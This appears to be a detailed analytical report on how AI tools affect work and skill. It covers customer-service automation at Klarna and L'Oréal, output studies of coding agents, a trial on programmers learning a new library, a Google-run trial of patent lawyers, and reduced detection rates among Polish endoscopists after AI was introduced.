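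Klarna continued to automate customer service. In November 2025 it said its chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Yet its spending on customer service and operations rose to $50 million in the third quarter, from $42 million a year earlier. Over the same period the number of active users grew 32% to 114 million, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth, from roughly 49 cents to 44 cents. That is consistent with real savings from AI, but the category includes more than support, and cost per customer can fall for other reasons as a company grows. The $60 million figure also depends on Klarna's estimate of what it would have spent without the chatbot, which nobody can observe directly.

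By February 2026, Klarna was inviting its most enthusiastic customers to work part-time in support, according to *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026). Siemiatkowski said in a podcast interview that AI would provide cheap service for easy questions and that human contact would be the "VIP experience", Customer Experience Dive reported. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that removing the easy questions should leave a more expert and better-paid job. Klarna's human agents may get harder questions, but recruiting customers who want some extra income does not look like a move towards a better-paid profession.

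Accounts differ on whether anyone was laid off. Customer Experience Dive wrote in 2025 that Klarna had dismissed customer-service staff. Siemiatkowski says that nobody lost a job, because the agents worked for outsourcing firms and moved to other clients. He may be right, but Klarna's headcount is no test of his claim because it never included outsourced agents. Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen 49% since the end of 2022, but that figure is for the whole company and does not show how support changed. Siemiatkowski expects the total to drop from about 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030.

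In November 2026, International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* still listed Klarna, along with the carmaker Ford, among companies rehiring people after disappointing results from AI. Klarna did return to hiring people for support, but its chatbot's reported workload grew afterwards, and the company still plans to shrink.

Other companies give AI tools to both support staff and customers. Advisers at the cosmetics group L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code, and now type a request instead. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) also describes tools that let shoppers at two of the group's brands track orders and get answers themselves. The 64% is the company's figure for the reduction in time taken to handle a case. It is not comparable with the 15% that Brynjolfsson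 and colleagues measured against agents without the tool, and a good part of the reduction may come from replacing clumsy software.

### From helping agents to replacing them

Companies recorded support chats long before they had AI assistants, and those recordings were enough to train the first tools. With an assistant, developers can also record what a competent support agent does with each suggestion, which is more useful to them. An agent who sends a suggested reply unchanged marks it as acceptable, while one who rewrites it supplies a correction alongside the original. The customer's response then helps to show whether the correction worked.

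If agents sent 95% of the suggested replies about passwords unchanged, but only 30% of those about payroll tax, their normal work would show their employer which questions the software might answer alone. The employer could automate the password chats, keep people on payroll tax, and use the corrections they already make there to improve the model until it can handle that topic too.

The tool in the 2020 rollout was far from that point, since agents followed only 38% of its suggestions on average. The rate rose over time, especially among agents who had been sceptical. But a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that software can work unsupervised. The best agents accepted more suggestions over time while the quality of their chats declined, so an employer that judged the tool by acceptance alone would have overestimated its performance.

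Past chats also help little when a product changes and customers report faults that no agent has seen. A person has to solve these first, unless the software can diagnose them from documentation or its own tests. One manager told the researchers that some contact centres already have their most skilled agents review AI suggestions and write better ones. That work uses their expertise more fully than answering routine chats, but a company may need only a few people to do it.

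## Programmers: more code, and less learned by beginners

Like some support agents, many programmers now review AI's work. They give a task to a coding agent (software that can edit files, run the program and correct its own errors) and then decide whether to accept the result. Programmers produce far more code this way, but that doesn't necessarily give customers more working software. Programmers may also learn little from code they accept without writing.

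### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. The company put no limit on the use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026.

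Output doubled in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of them. The order itself made little difference. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and was higher the more they had used it.

He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison, as in the study of support agents, and attributed an increase of roughly 50% to developers' own use of the tools. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, for all developers at once. It may be due to better models and automated reviewers, or to changes unrelated to AI.

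The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't meeting the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Junior and senior engineers gained about equally, but the age of the code made a larger difference. Output rose 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance.

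The extra code gave reviewers more work. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from 19%. Even so, developers did not have to undo a larger share of merged changes than before. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about security holes or code that is hard to modify, because those problems can take years to surface.

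### Where the gain is lost

A merged pull request is not yet a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared their output at six stages of production. A commit is a saved batch of changes, and a release is a version the developer publishes for others to use.

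| Stage | Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | Agent that works alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Some developers also use agents that work alone for long periods. With all three kinds of tool, commits rise by about 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

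People often adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate its effect. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool. Their commits rose by 23% in the long run, far less than the 109% for agents working alongside developers. Part of the drop between the first two rows may also not be real, because agents tend to write wordy code, but that cannot explain the losses in the lower rows.

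Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. After AI has written the code, somebody still has to fit it into the rest of the program, review it, test it and decide that it is ready. Suppose output at one stage grows by a factor *A* while human effort at the next stage stays the same. In their model, output at the next stage then grows by a factor of

(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

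Here *θ* measures how much a stage depends on the previous stage's output, and *σ* measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete figures are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so *ρ* = −3. If developers write twice as many lines, the formula gives 43% more files, 25% more commits and, after three more stages, only 8% more releases. Even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

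This simple model uses two adjustable numbers to fit five results, and it assumes that developers do not shift their time towards the later stages. It also stops applying once AI takes over those stages, as it has begun to do. Agents that work alone increased commits by 34% but pull requests by 72%, because they submit pull requests themselves.

The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people have no extra time to use them. Their data exclude software that companies write for internal use.

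The results don't clearly point to either more or fewer jobs for programmers. In an interview for MIT's business school, reported by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer suggested that teams might get smaller, and that employers might either move people to the later stages or keep everyone and run more teams. Payroll records, which a later section examines, better show what employers have done with young programmers.

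### A trial with 52 programmers

None of these output figures measure how skilled programmers are without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial with 52 programmers who used the Python language at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library. A library is a collection of ready-made code, and Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as carrying on with other work while it waits for data.

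The trial went as follows:

1. Everyone did a short warm-up exercise without AI.
2. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. One was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the other was to retrieve records and deal with missing ones. All had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution on request.
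3. Everyone took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts.

The researchers told participants that they should work fast and that a quiz would follow. They left code-writing questions out of the quiz, partly because programmers can easily look up syntax.

According to Anthropic, which ran the study, participants with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, though the paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group without AI to about its 23rd percentile. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors.

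The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, so the time limit may have hidden part of the saving. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, those with AI were clearly faster because the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints to the main trial. The result therefore does not rule out that AI saves programmers time.

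Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, so it would presumably have preferred a different result. Shen and Tamkin also registered their plan and grading rubric in advance. The assistant in the trial ran on GPT-4o, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants with AI into six groups.

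| What participants did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
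| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other twelve averaged 33%. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it took longer but made no noticeable difference to the score.

Errors may explain much of this. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some were typos, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling a function without telling the program to wait for its result. A programmer has to learn the idea the quiz tested to fix that kind of error.

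These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the main result because the groups are tiny and participants sorted themselves into them, which Fan points out is a weakness of such trials. The table makes it plausible that people can use AI and still learn, but an employer cannot assume that telling staff to ask more questions would raise their scores to 69%.

### Objections to the result

The trial had only 52 participants, so the estimate could be well off in either direction. They were new to Trio but not to programming. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The trial therefore tested how working programmers pick up an unfamiliar tool, and it is weaker evidence of how a recruit learns the trade over several years.

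The quiz came straight after the tasks, so people without AI might have had the material fresher in mind. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a later experiment with 55 students. Those who coded with AI scored 89% on the assignment, against 69% for those without, but remembered less of the content (41% against 53%). The gap was the same 48 hours later. In part of the memory test, students had to recall a line from their own submission, which is harder if they did not write it. Two days is also a short time, and nobody has yet run a comparable trial over a programmer's first year. Results from trials in other subjects are mixed and depend heavily on how the tool behaves.

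GPT-4o in a chat window is also old technology. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm, because people using them have even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that could edit their code, while the rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent produced better games faster, but they understood their own code much less well, by more than 0.8 SD.

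All the students then had to add features using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. A manager who looked only at the finished games would have concluded that the agent helped at both stages.

A more fundamental objection is that these skills may no longer matter. If agents write the code, programmers may have as little need to know Trio as to know how to do long division. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The company that He and colleagues studied moved partway toward ending human code review, and the rate at which changes were later undone did not rise.

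### What supervising an agent requires

A person who supervises an agent has to specify what the program should do, choose tests that would expose a failure, judge whether the result is good enough, and work out what went wrong when the agent gets stuck. This requires understanding programming concepts, but not remembering syntax. For example, a payment program that starts to save a record and does not wait for the save to finish may pass a simple test and lose data on a busy day. A supervisor who does not understand why the program should wait has no reason to ask for a test under heavy load.

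Most people do not check AI-written code closely. In a survey of 116 people, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that only 25% read every line of it before running it, and 93% said AI had solved a problem for them that they then did not understand. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that, among scientists who program, those with less than about four years' experience trust the AI more than themselves, while those with more experience trust themselves more. Novices are therefore the most inclined to accept the AI's mistakes.

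Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest body of evidence on who succeeds with agents, analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model rated each user's expertise from the session transcript. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about a new programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can still be an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notices when the script breaks one.

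On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate or higher expertise. A session counted as a verified success if the model rated the user's goal as achieved and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

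Some of this gap may come from the method. The model judged users' expertise partly by what they asked Claude to verify, and users who ask for tests also leave more evidence of success. But a gap remains on a looser measure that does not require such evidence, with 77% of novices' sessions at least partly succeeding, against about 91% of other users' sessions. Anthropic cannot see whether anyone used the code afterwards. It also has an obvious interest in the message that expertise improves results with its product and that the product works for people in every profession.

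The analysis partly supports the sceptics. Formal training in programming made surprisingly little difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, although people outside software may have attempted easier programs. Most of the benefit of expertise came from reaching an intermediate level, and mastery added little more.

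Evidence conflicts on how years of experience, as distinct from expertise in a task, affect the gains from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers in which the less experienced used AI most but experienced ones got the productivity gains. He et al. found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. Both studies measure output with AI available, so neither can show whether juniors are becoming seniors.

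Reading every line of code is already uncommon, and it will probably matter less as automated checks improve. Understanding how a program works and why it fails is harder to do without, as long as a person has to answer for the result. But practice at this is becoming scarcer. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions that people spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. If this is because agents now make fewer mistakes, users benefit, but beginners are left as short of practice as Bainbridge's later operators. Beginners whose employer also demands twice the output have a reason to let AI write everything. That was the fastest way through Shen and Tamkin's tasks, but it led to a score of 39%.

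## Patent lawyers: a three-month trial that tested people with the tool and without it

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American law firms for three months, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers worked with AI for at most 35 minutes before their quiz. David Autor is the MIT economist behind the expertise theory, and his six co-authors work for Google. Two-thirds of the lawyers got an AI drafting tool, and they wrote better drafts with it. Later, everyone had to work without AI. Among the lawyers who had been given the tool, only the experienced ones then did better on average than colleagues who had never had it.

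### What a patent claim does

A patent application describes an invention and ends with a numbered list of claims, which define what other people may not make, use or sell without permission. Suppose an inventor designs a travel cup with a magnet that keeps the lid shut. Her lawyer might write:

1. A drinking vessel comprising a body, a lid, and a magnet that holds the lid against the body.
2. The vessel of claim 1, wherein a silicone ring surrounds the magnet.

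Claim 1 is independent, meaning it stands alone. Claim 2 is a dependent claim, which includes everything in claim 1 and adds a detail, so it covers fewer products. If someone finds an older cup with a magnetic lid, claim 1 fails, but claim 2 may survive if the ring is a real advance.

The wording decides how much the patent is worth. If claim 1 said "a steel body", a competitor could probably sell the same cup in plastic and owe nothing. If it left out the magnet and covered any vessel with a lid that stays shut, the patent office would reject it, because such vessels are very old. US examiners also read each claim as broadly as is reasonable, which makes the claim more likely to cover older products.

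Some mistakes are harder to spot, such as using words like "must" and "essential", which can narrow a patent unnecessarily. Patent lawyers call these words "patent profanity". If the description calls the silicone ring essential, a competitor can argue that a cup without one falls outside the patent.

A sentence with this kind of mistake can read well, and a court may not examine it for years, if ever. Beginners therefore need years of practice and depend on senior lawyers to correct their drafts. They have had plenty of practice because drafting has been slow. Schick (2026), in *How AI Drafting Should Transform Patent Filing Strategies*, writes that for most of modern patent practice, turning an inventor's disclosure into claims with a full description and drawings took tens of attorney hours.

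### How the trial worked

Google invited 24 firms that regularly handle its patents, and 11 agreed, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean. A lottery within each firm gave the tool to 90 lawyers in all and left the other 43 without it until the trial ended. The lawyers earned their normal contract rate for time spent on the test tasks.

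The tool, InFlow, was an unreleased writing program from Google Labs. It could rewrite a selected passage, insert text that fitted its surroundings, comment on a draft from the viewpoint of an editor, an expert or a reader, and check a document for inconsistencies using rules the lawyer had set. Lawyers could use it in their daily work as well as in the tests. They also got optional training and a collection of prompts for patent work. The trial ran from May 2025 to February 2026. During that time, Google updated the tool several times and at one point changed its main chat model to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

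Everyone had three tasks to do:

| When | Task | Who could use AI | People who finished (without tool / with tool) | Effect of having the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 days | Draft five to seven dependent claims and a description | Tool group | 35 / 70 | +0.34 SD |
| After 90 days | The same for another, harder invention | Tool group | 31 / 67 | +0.38 SD |
| After 90 days | Correct a flawed draft | Nobody | 29 / 62 | Seniors +0.45 SD, juniors no average gain |

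For the drafting tasks, lawyers received drawings and notes from a fictional inventor. For the last task, they received a draft full of errors of substance and style. They had to mark corrections to the title, field, background, summary and claims, and write five to ten comments on the draft's strengths and weaknesses. Senior lawyers routinely do this kind of review.

Six attorneys at a separate firm graded the work. Each piece went to two of them, chosen at random, who did not know whether its author had the tool. They gave separate scores from one to five for whether the patent would hold up in court, technical accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity", meaning wording as broad and flexible as the rules allow.

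### Better drafts with the tool

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.34 SD moves a lawyer from the middle of the group without AI to about its 63rd percentile, and a gain of 0.38 SD moves her to the 65th. Lawyers near the top or bottom of the group pass fewer people for the same rise in score, because fewer scores are close to theirs. Averaged over all lawyers, 0.34 SD comes to about 10 percentile points, the figure Park quotes from the researchers' blog post.

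Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) gained more than seniors, the same pattern as among the support agents. The overall gain was about the same in both rounds, which gives little sign that lawyers got more out of the tool with practice. However, the second invention was harder, and the software had changed between rounds.

### Only seniors improved without it

In the review task, seniors who had used the tool for three months scored about 0.45 SD higher than seniors who had not. That would move a lawyer from the middle of the group to about the 67th percentile. Juniors who had used the tool scored no better on average than other juniors, but they had "more strong scores and more low scores", according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*

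Autor described AI as "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in written answers to Lichtenberg (2026) for *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*. Juniors' drafts improved most with the tool, which closed part of their gap with seniors. But juniors also seemed to have learned least, because when lawyers worked without the tool, the gap was wider among those who had used AI than among those who had not.

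Autor attributes this to senior lawyers already understanding what makes a patent strong, which let them learn from the tool. Suppose the tool suggests replacing "a magnet" in the cup claim with "a magnetic retention element". A senior lawyer can ask whether the new phrase also covers a cup with a magnetised steel rim, whether the description supports that, and whether an older product already has one. She learns from working through these questions, whether or not she accepts the suggestion. A junior lawyer who does not know to ask them may accept it because it sounds professional.

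Some independent evidence suggests that experts and novices use AI in these different ways. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically. Novices more often copied its answers, delegated the work and checked it superficially. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding also tended to finish less of the task, which gives busy juniors a reason to avoid working that way. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, expects AI to mainly benefit practitioners who know enough to challenge it and notice what is missing. Neither source measures whether experts learn more from AI over time.

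There are two less flattering possible explanations for the seniors' gain on the review task. AI had generated the flawed draft, so lawyers who had spent three months correcting AI text may have known what faults to look for. The tool also had a function for finding inconsistencies, and using it may have given them practice at a similar task. Seniors could have benefited more from either experience because reviewing drafts is already a large part of their job.

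The lawyers with the tool also never had to draft a claim without it during the trial. Juniors may have picked up drafting skills that a review task does not measure, or they may have become worse at writing claims alone.

### Very few juniors took the last test

Only 24 juniors completed the review task, 17 who had used the tool and 7 who had not. When scores are in SD units, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly

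margin = 1.96 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in each group. For the juniors this gives about 0.9 SD in either direction. The true average effect on juniors could therefore be a large gain, or a loss as big as the 0.74 SD that Shen and Tamkin found among programmers.

The result for seniors is firmer but still uncertain. It compares 45 lawyers with 22, which gives a margin of error of about 0.5 SD, slightly more than the gain itself. The margins on the two drafting results are about 0.4 SD. Comparing colleagues within the same firm should narrow all these margins, because it removes differences between firms. But the idea that AI widens skill gaps depends on the difference between the seniors' gain and the juniors', which combines the uncertainty of both. By this rough calculation, the margin on that difference is about 1 SD, more than twice the difference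 itself.

The wider spread among juniors is at least as doubtful. Seventeen people will usually cover a wider range of scores than seven, even if the tool has no effect. If the wider spread is real, it would fit the programming trial, in which people who asked AI for explanations did well on the quiz and those who handed over the work did badly. The average would then be zero even though some juniors learned a lot and others fell behind.

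Chance matters more because nobody measured how well the lawyers reviewed drafts before they got the tool. In Fan's notation, the trial has *K*₁ but not *K*₀. Random assignment normally makes up for this, but one unusually good or bad lawyer can shift the average of a group of seven. The plan registered before the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), had lawyers correcting sample drafts in both rounds, which would have helped, and allowed for up to 350 participants. It distinguished juniors from experts but gave no cutoff in years. The seven-year cutoff follows industry custom, on the advice of Google's own lawyers.

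### Dropouts, graders and Google

Almost a third of the lawyers did not finish the trial. The dropout rates were nearly equal, at 31% with the tool and 33% without, so the tool did not simply drive people away. The two groups could still have lost different kinds of people. For example, if juniors who disliked the tool left one group and the busiest juniors left the other, the remaining lawyers would no longer be comparable.

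The graders often disagreed. The two scores for each piece of work had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If the disagreement is random, it makes effects look smaller, because it widens the spread of scores against which effects are measured. With perfectly consistent graders, the 0.34 SD gain in drafting might have been about 0.4 SD. Random disagreement cannot create a gain on average, but it makes a chance result more likely in a group as small as the juniors.

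A separate problem would arise if the graders all preferred polished writing, a preference that may have misled graders in the consulting trial. The risk is lower in the patent trial because its graders were specialists and scored accuracy separately. It hardly arises in the review task, where nobody had AI.

Google had several interests in the outcome. It made the tool, paid the direct costs of the study, employs six of the seven authors and is a client of all 11 firms. Lichtenberg also reports that MIT's ethics committee decided that MIT was not engaged in the research, while Google calls the study independent research that Autor did as a visiting fellow. Under the registered plan, two lawyers would get the tool for every one who did not, partly because of recruiting constraints and partly to meet Google's "product user acquisition goals".

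These interests are a reason for caution about the drafting results in particular, because a company that both sells AI and buys patents would like to hear that AI improves drafts. Blind grading by an outside firm is a strong safeguard, but it does not stop lawyers from making an extra effort with a tool that an important client has given them. The original plan also called for Google's patent lawyers to grade real applications from before and during the trial, which would be a better guide to everyday work than drafts for imaginary inventors.

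### No gain is not a loss

Juniors with the tool ended the three months with about the same average score as those without it. Both groups did patent work during that time and presumably learned from it, so the best single estimate is that the tool neither sped up nor slowed their learning. The trial found neither deskilling nor never-skilling on average, but it was too small to rule them out.

Three months is also a small part of training that takes years. A small difference in learning speed would barely show after 90 days but could be large after seven years. But juniors may learn little from AI at first and more once they know enough to question it. Trials with students, including one in law, provide more evidence about beginners.

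### Who pays for junior lawyers to practise

Law firms have traditionally trained juniors on work that clients pay for. A junior who drafts 20 applications a year at 30 hours each gets 600 hours of paid practice. If AI cuts each draft to 10 hours, the junior loses 400 of those hours unless clients order more applications. The firm can ask the junior to check AI drafts instead, but on average, three months with an AI tool did not make the trial's juniors better at checking drafts.

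Clients have good reason to push for the change. In October 2026, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted patents to human ones, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. But under US Patent and Trademark Office guidance, practitioners must still check the accuracy of what they submit, whether or not AI wrote it, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. Firms will therefore need people who can review drafts, even if fewer are needed to write them.

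Nordqvist suggests that employers ask juniors to explain the reasoning behind a draft, or to review a prepared example before they consult the assistant. The trial tested neither idea. Both would take time that firms cannot easily bill to a client, and a firm that pays for the training may lose the lawyer to a competitor.

Clients' rules may preserve some of the old practice. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, note that some clients restrict AI in their instructions to outside lawyers, and that firms may need a client's consent before putting confidential information into an AI tool. Juniors presumably still draft by hand where clients don't allow AI. But clients have most reason to forbid AI when a lot is at stake, and firms are unlikely to give that work to beginners.

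Figures for the wider legal market do not show a collapse in demand for lawyers. Zhang and colleagues found that the largest US firms reported 13% more revenue in 2025 on nearly the same number of billable hours. Demand grew faster at lower-priced firms. Firms that earn less per lawyer also report using AI more extensively, which may help them win work from expensive competitors. Billable hours in patent work were already falling before generative AI became widely available, so a drop in hiring of junior patent lawyers would not by itself be evidence that AI had replaced them.

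Companies have not clearly moved the work to their own legal departments either. In 2024, 29.0% of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal-services industry, compared with 28.7% in 2019. One possible reason is that AI still struggles with long legal assignments. In an October 2026 test of AI agents on legal work, the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. (Zhang and her co-authors work for micro1, a company that publishes legal AI benchmarks, but this test came from other firms.)

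The largest firms are bringing in more revenue without an increase in hours, so they have the money to train juniors but no obvious reason to hire more of them. The employment figures cover lawyers of all ages, so they would hardly change for several years if a firm kept its senior lawyers and halved its recruitment.

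## Endoscopists: what happened to detection rates when the AI was off

In one study, nineteen very experienced endoscopists (doctors who examine the gut with a flexible camera) in Poland found fewer precancerous growths in examinations without AI once their clinics had started using it for other examinations. By contrast, senior patent lawyers seemed to be better at reviewing drafts without an AI tool after three months of using it.

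In a colonoscopy, the doctor pushes a thin tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while watching a monitor for growths called polyps. One common type, the adenoma, can turn into cancer, so doctors remove it. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, probably because those doctors inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

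The AI tool is an image-recognition program that analyses the video in real time and draws a box on the monitor around anything that looks like a polyp. Sometimes it also plays a sound. The doctor decides whether the box marks a polyp or something else, such as a reflection of light. The tool cannot steer the tube or remove anything, so a clinic still needs an endoscopist for every examination.

Endoscopists are a good test of deskilling among experts. The Polish doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average, so a decline would not be a failure to learn. Clinics can calculate the adenoma detection rate with the AI on or off, and unlike the scores for patent drafts, it does not depend on graders' taste. But nobody knows how many adenomas a patient really had. Men and older people tend to have more, so a doctor's rate also depends on which patients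 come in.

### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four clinics taking part in a randomised trial of AI. The clinics installed the tool in late 2021. From then on it switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after installation, to give doctors time to get used to the tool. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after.

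Before the AI was installed, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it was installed, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%). That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations (95% confidence interval 16 to 105 fewer). Most adenomas never become cancer, so this does not mean 60 missed cancers.

### Objections and replies

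The patients examined after the AI arrived included more men (45% against 38%), which should have raised the detection rate, and were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later group. A drop of that size would take a detection rate of 28.4% down to about 21.5%, so age and sex do not explain the fall.

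In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks the groups probably still differ in other ways. They may differ in the reason for the examination, which the researchers did not know for 37% of patients. Detection can vary widely with the reason. In a later Norwegian trial, doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients who came for a check after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in 30% of those who came because of symptoms.

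Zhou also notes that the study did not report withdrawal times, which are how long doctors spent looking as they drew the tube back. Doctors who rush may miss more, and these doctors had become busier. The study counted 795 colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. Withdrawal times would help test this but might not settle it, because doctors who have come to trust the AI may also speed up.

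The study included only 19 doctors. Most had lower detection rates in the later period, so one or two poor performers did not cause the whole decline. But they averaged only about 34 examinations without AI in that period, too few to show much about any one doctor. Their rates were also low to begin with, below the US target of 35%, and the result may not carry over to doctors with higher rates.

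Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find the study's other results hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance. But that is a fall of 20%, almost the same in proportion as the fall in the detection rate, so the objection is weaker than it sounds. A stronger objection is that the number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. These are so rare that the data cannot exclude a fall of nearly half, but if the decline in detection was real, doctors may mostly have missed smaller and less dangerous adenomas.

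Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. By comparison, Scientific American reports that accountants in a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila had used their software for more than a decade before it was taken away and they found they had forgotten how to do routine tasks. A change of habit seems more likely. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the AI was on. They may have been waiting for the AI's box to appear, and may have kept waiting when the AI was off.

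Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter printed under the same title as the study, call the longer-term change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors practise spotting them less and may give more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or judging what they find. On this view, their detection rates might recover quickly if they went back to searching as they used to, but patients examined without AI before then could still have polyps missed.

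Budzyń and two co-authors replied to critics, including van de Sande and colleagues, that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that only rigorous trials could settle the question. They also argued that deskilling may have inflated the apparent benefit of AI in earlier trials. Across 20 randomised trials, detection rates were 8.1 percentage points higher with AI. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI was introduced, and now find them in 30% with AI and 22% without it. A trial comparing the two current rates would report a gain of eight points, although detection with AI is only two points higher than it was before AI was introduced.

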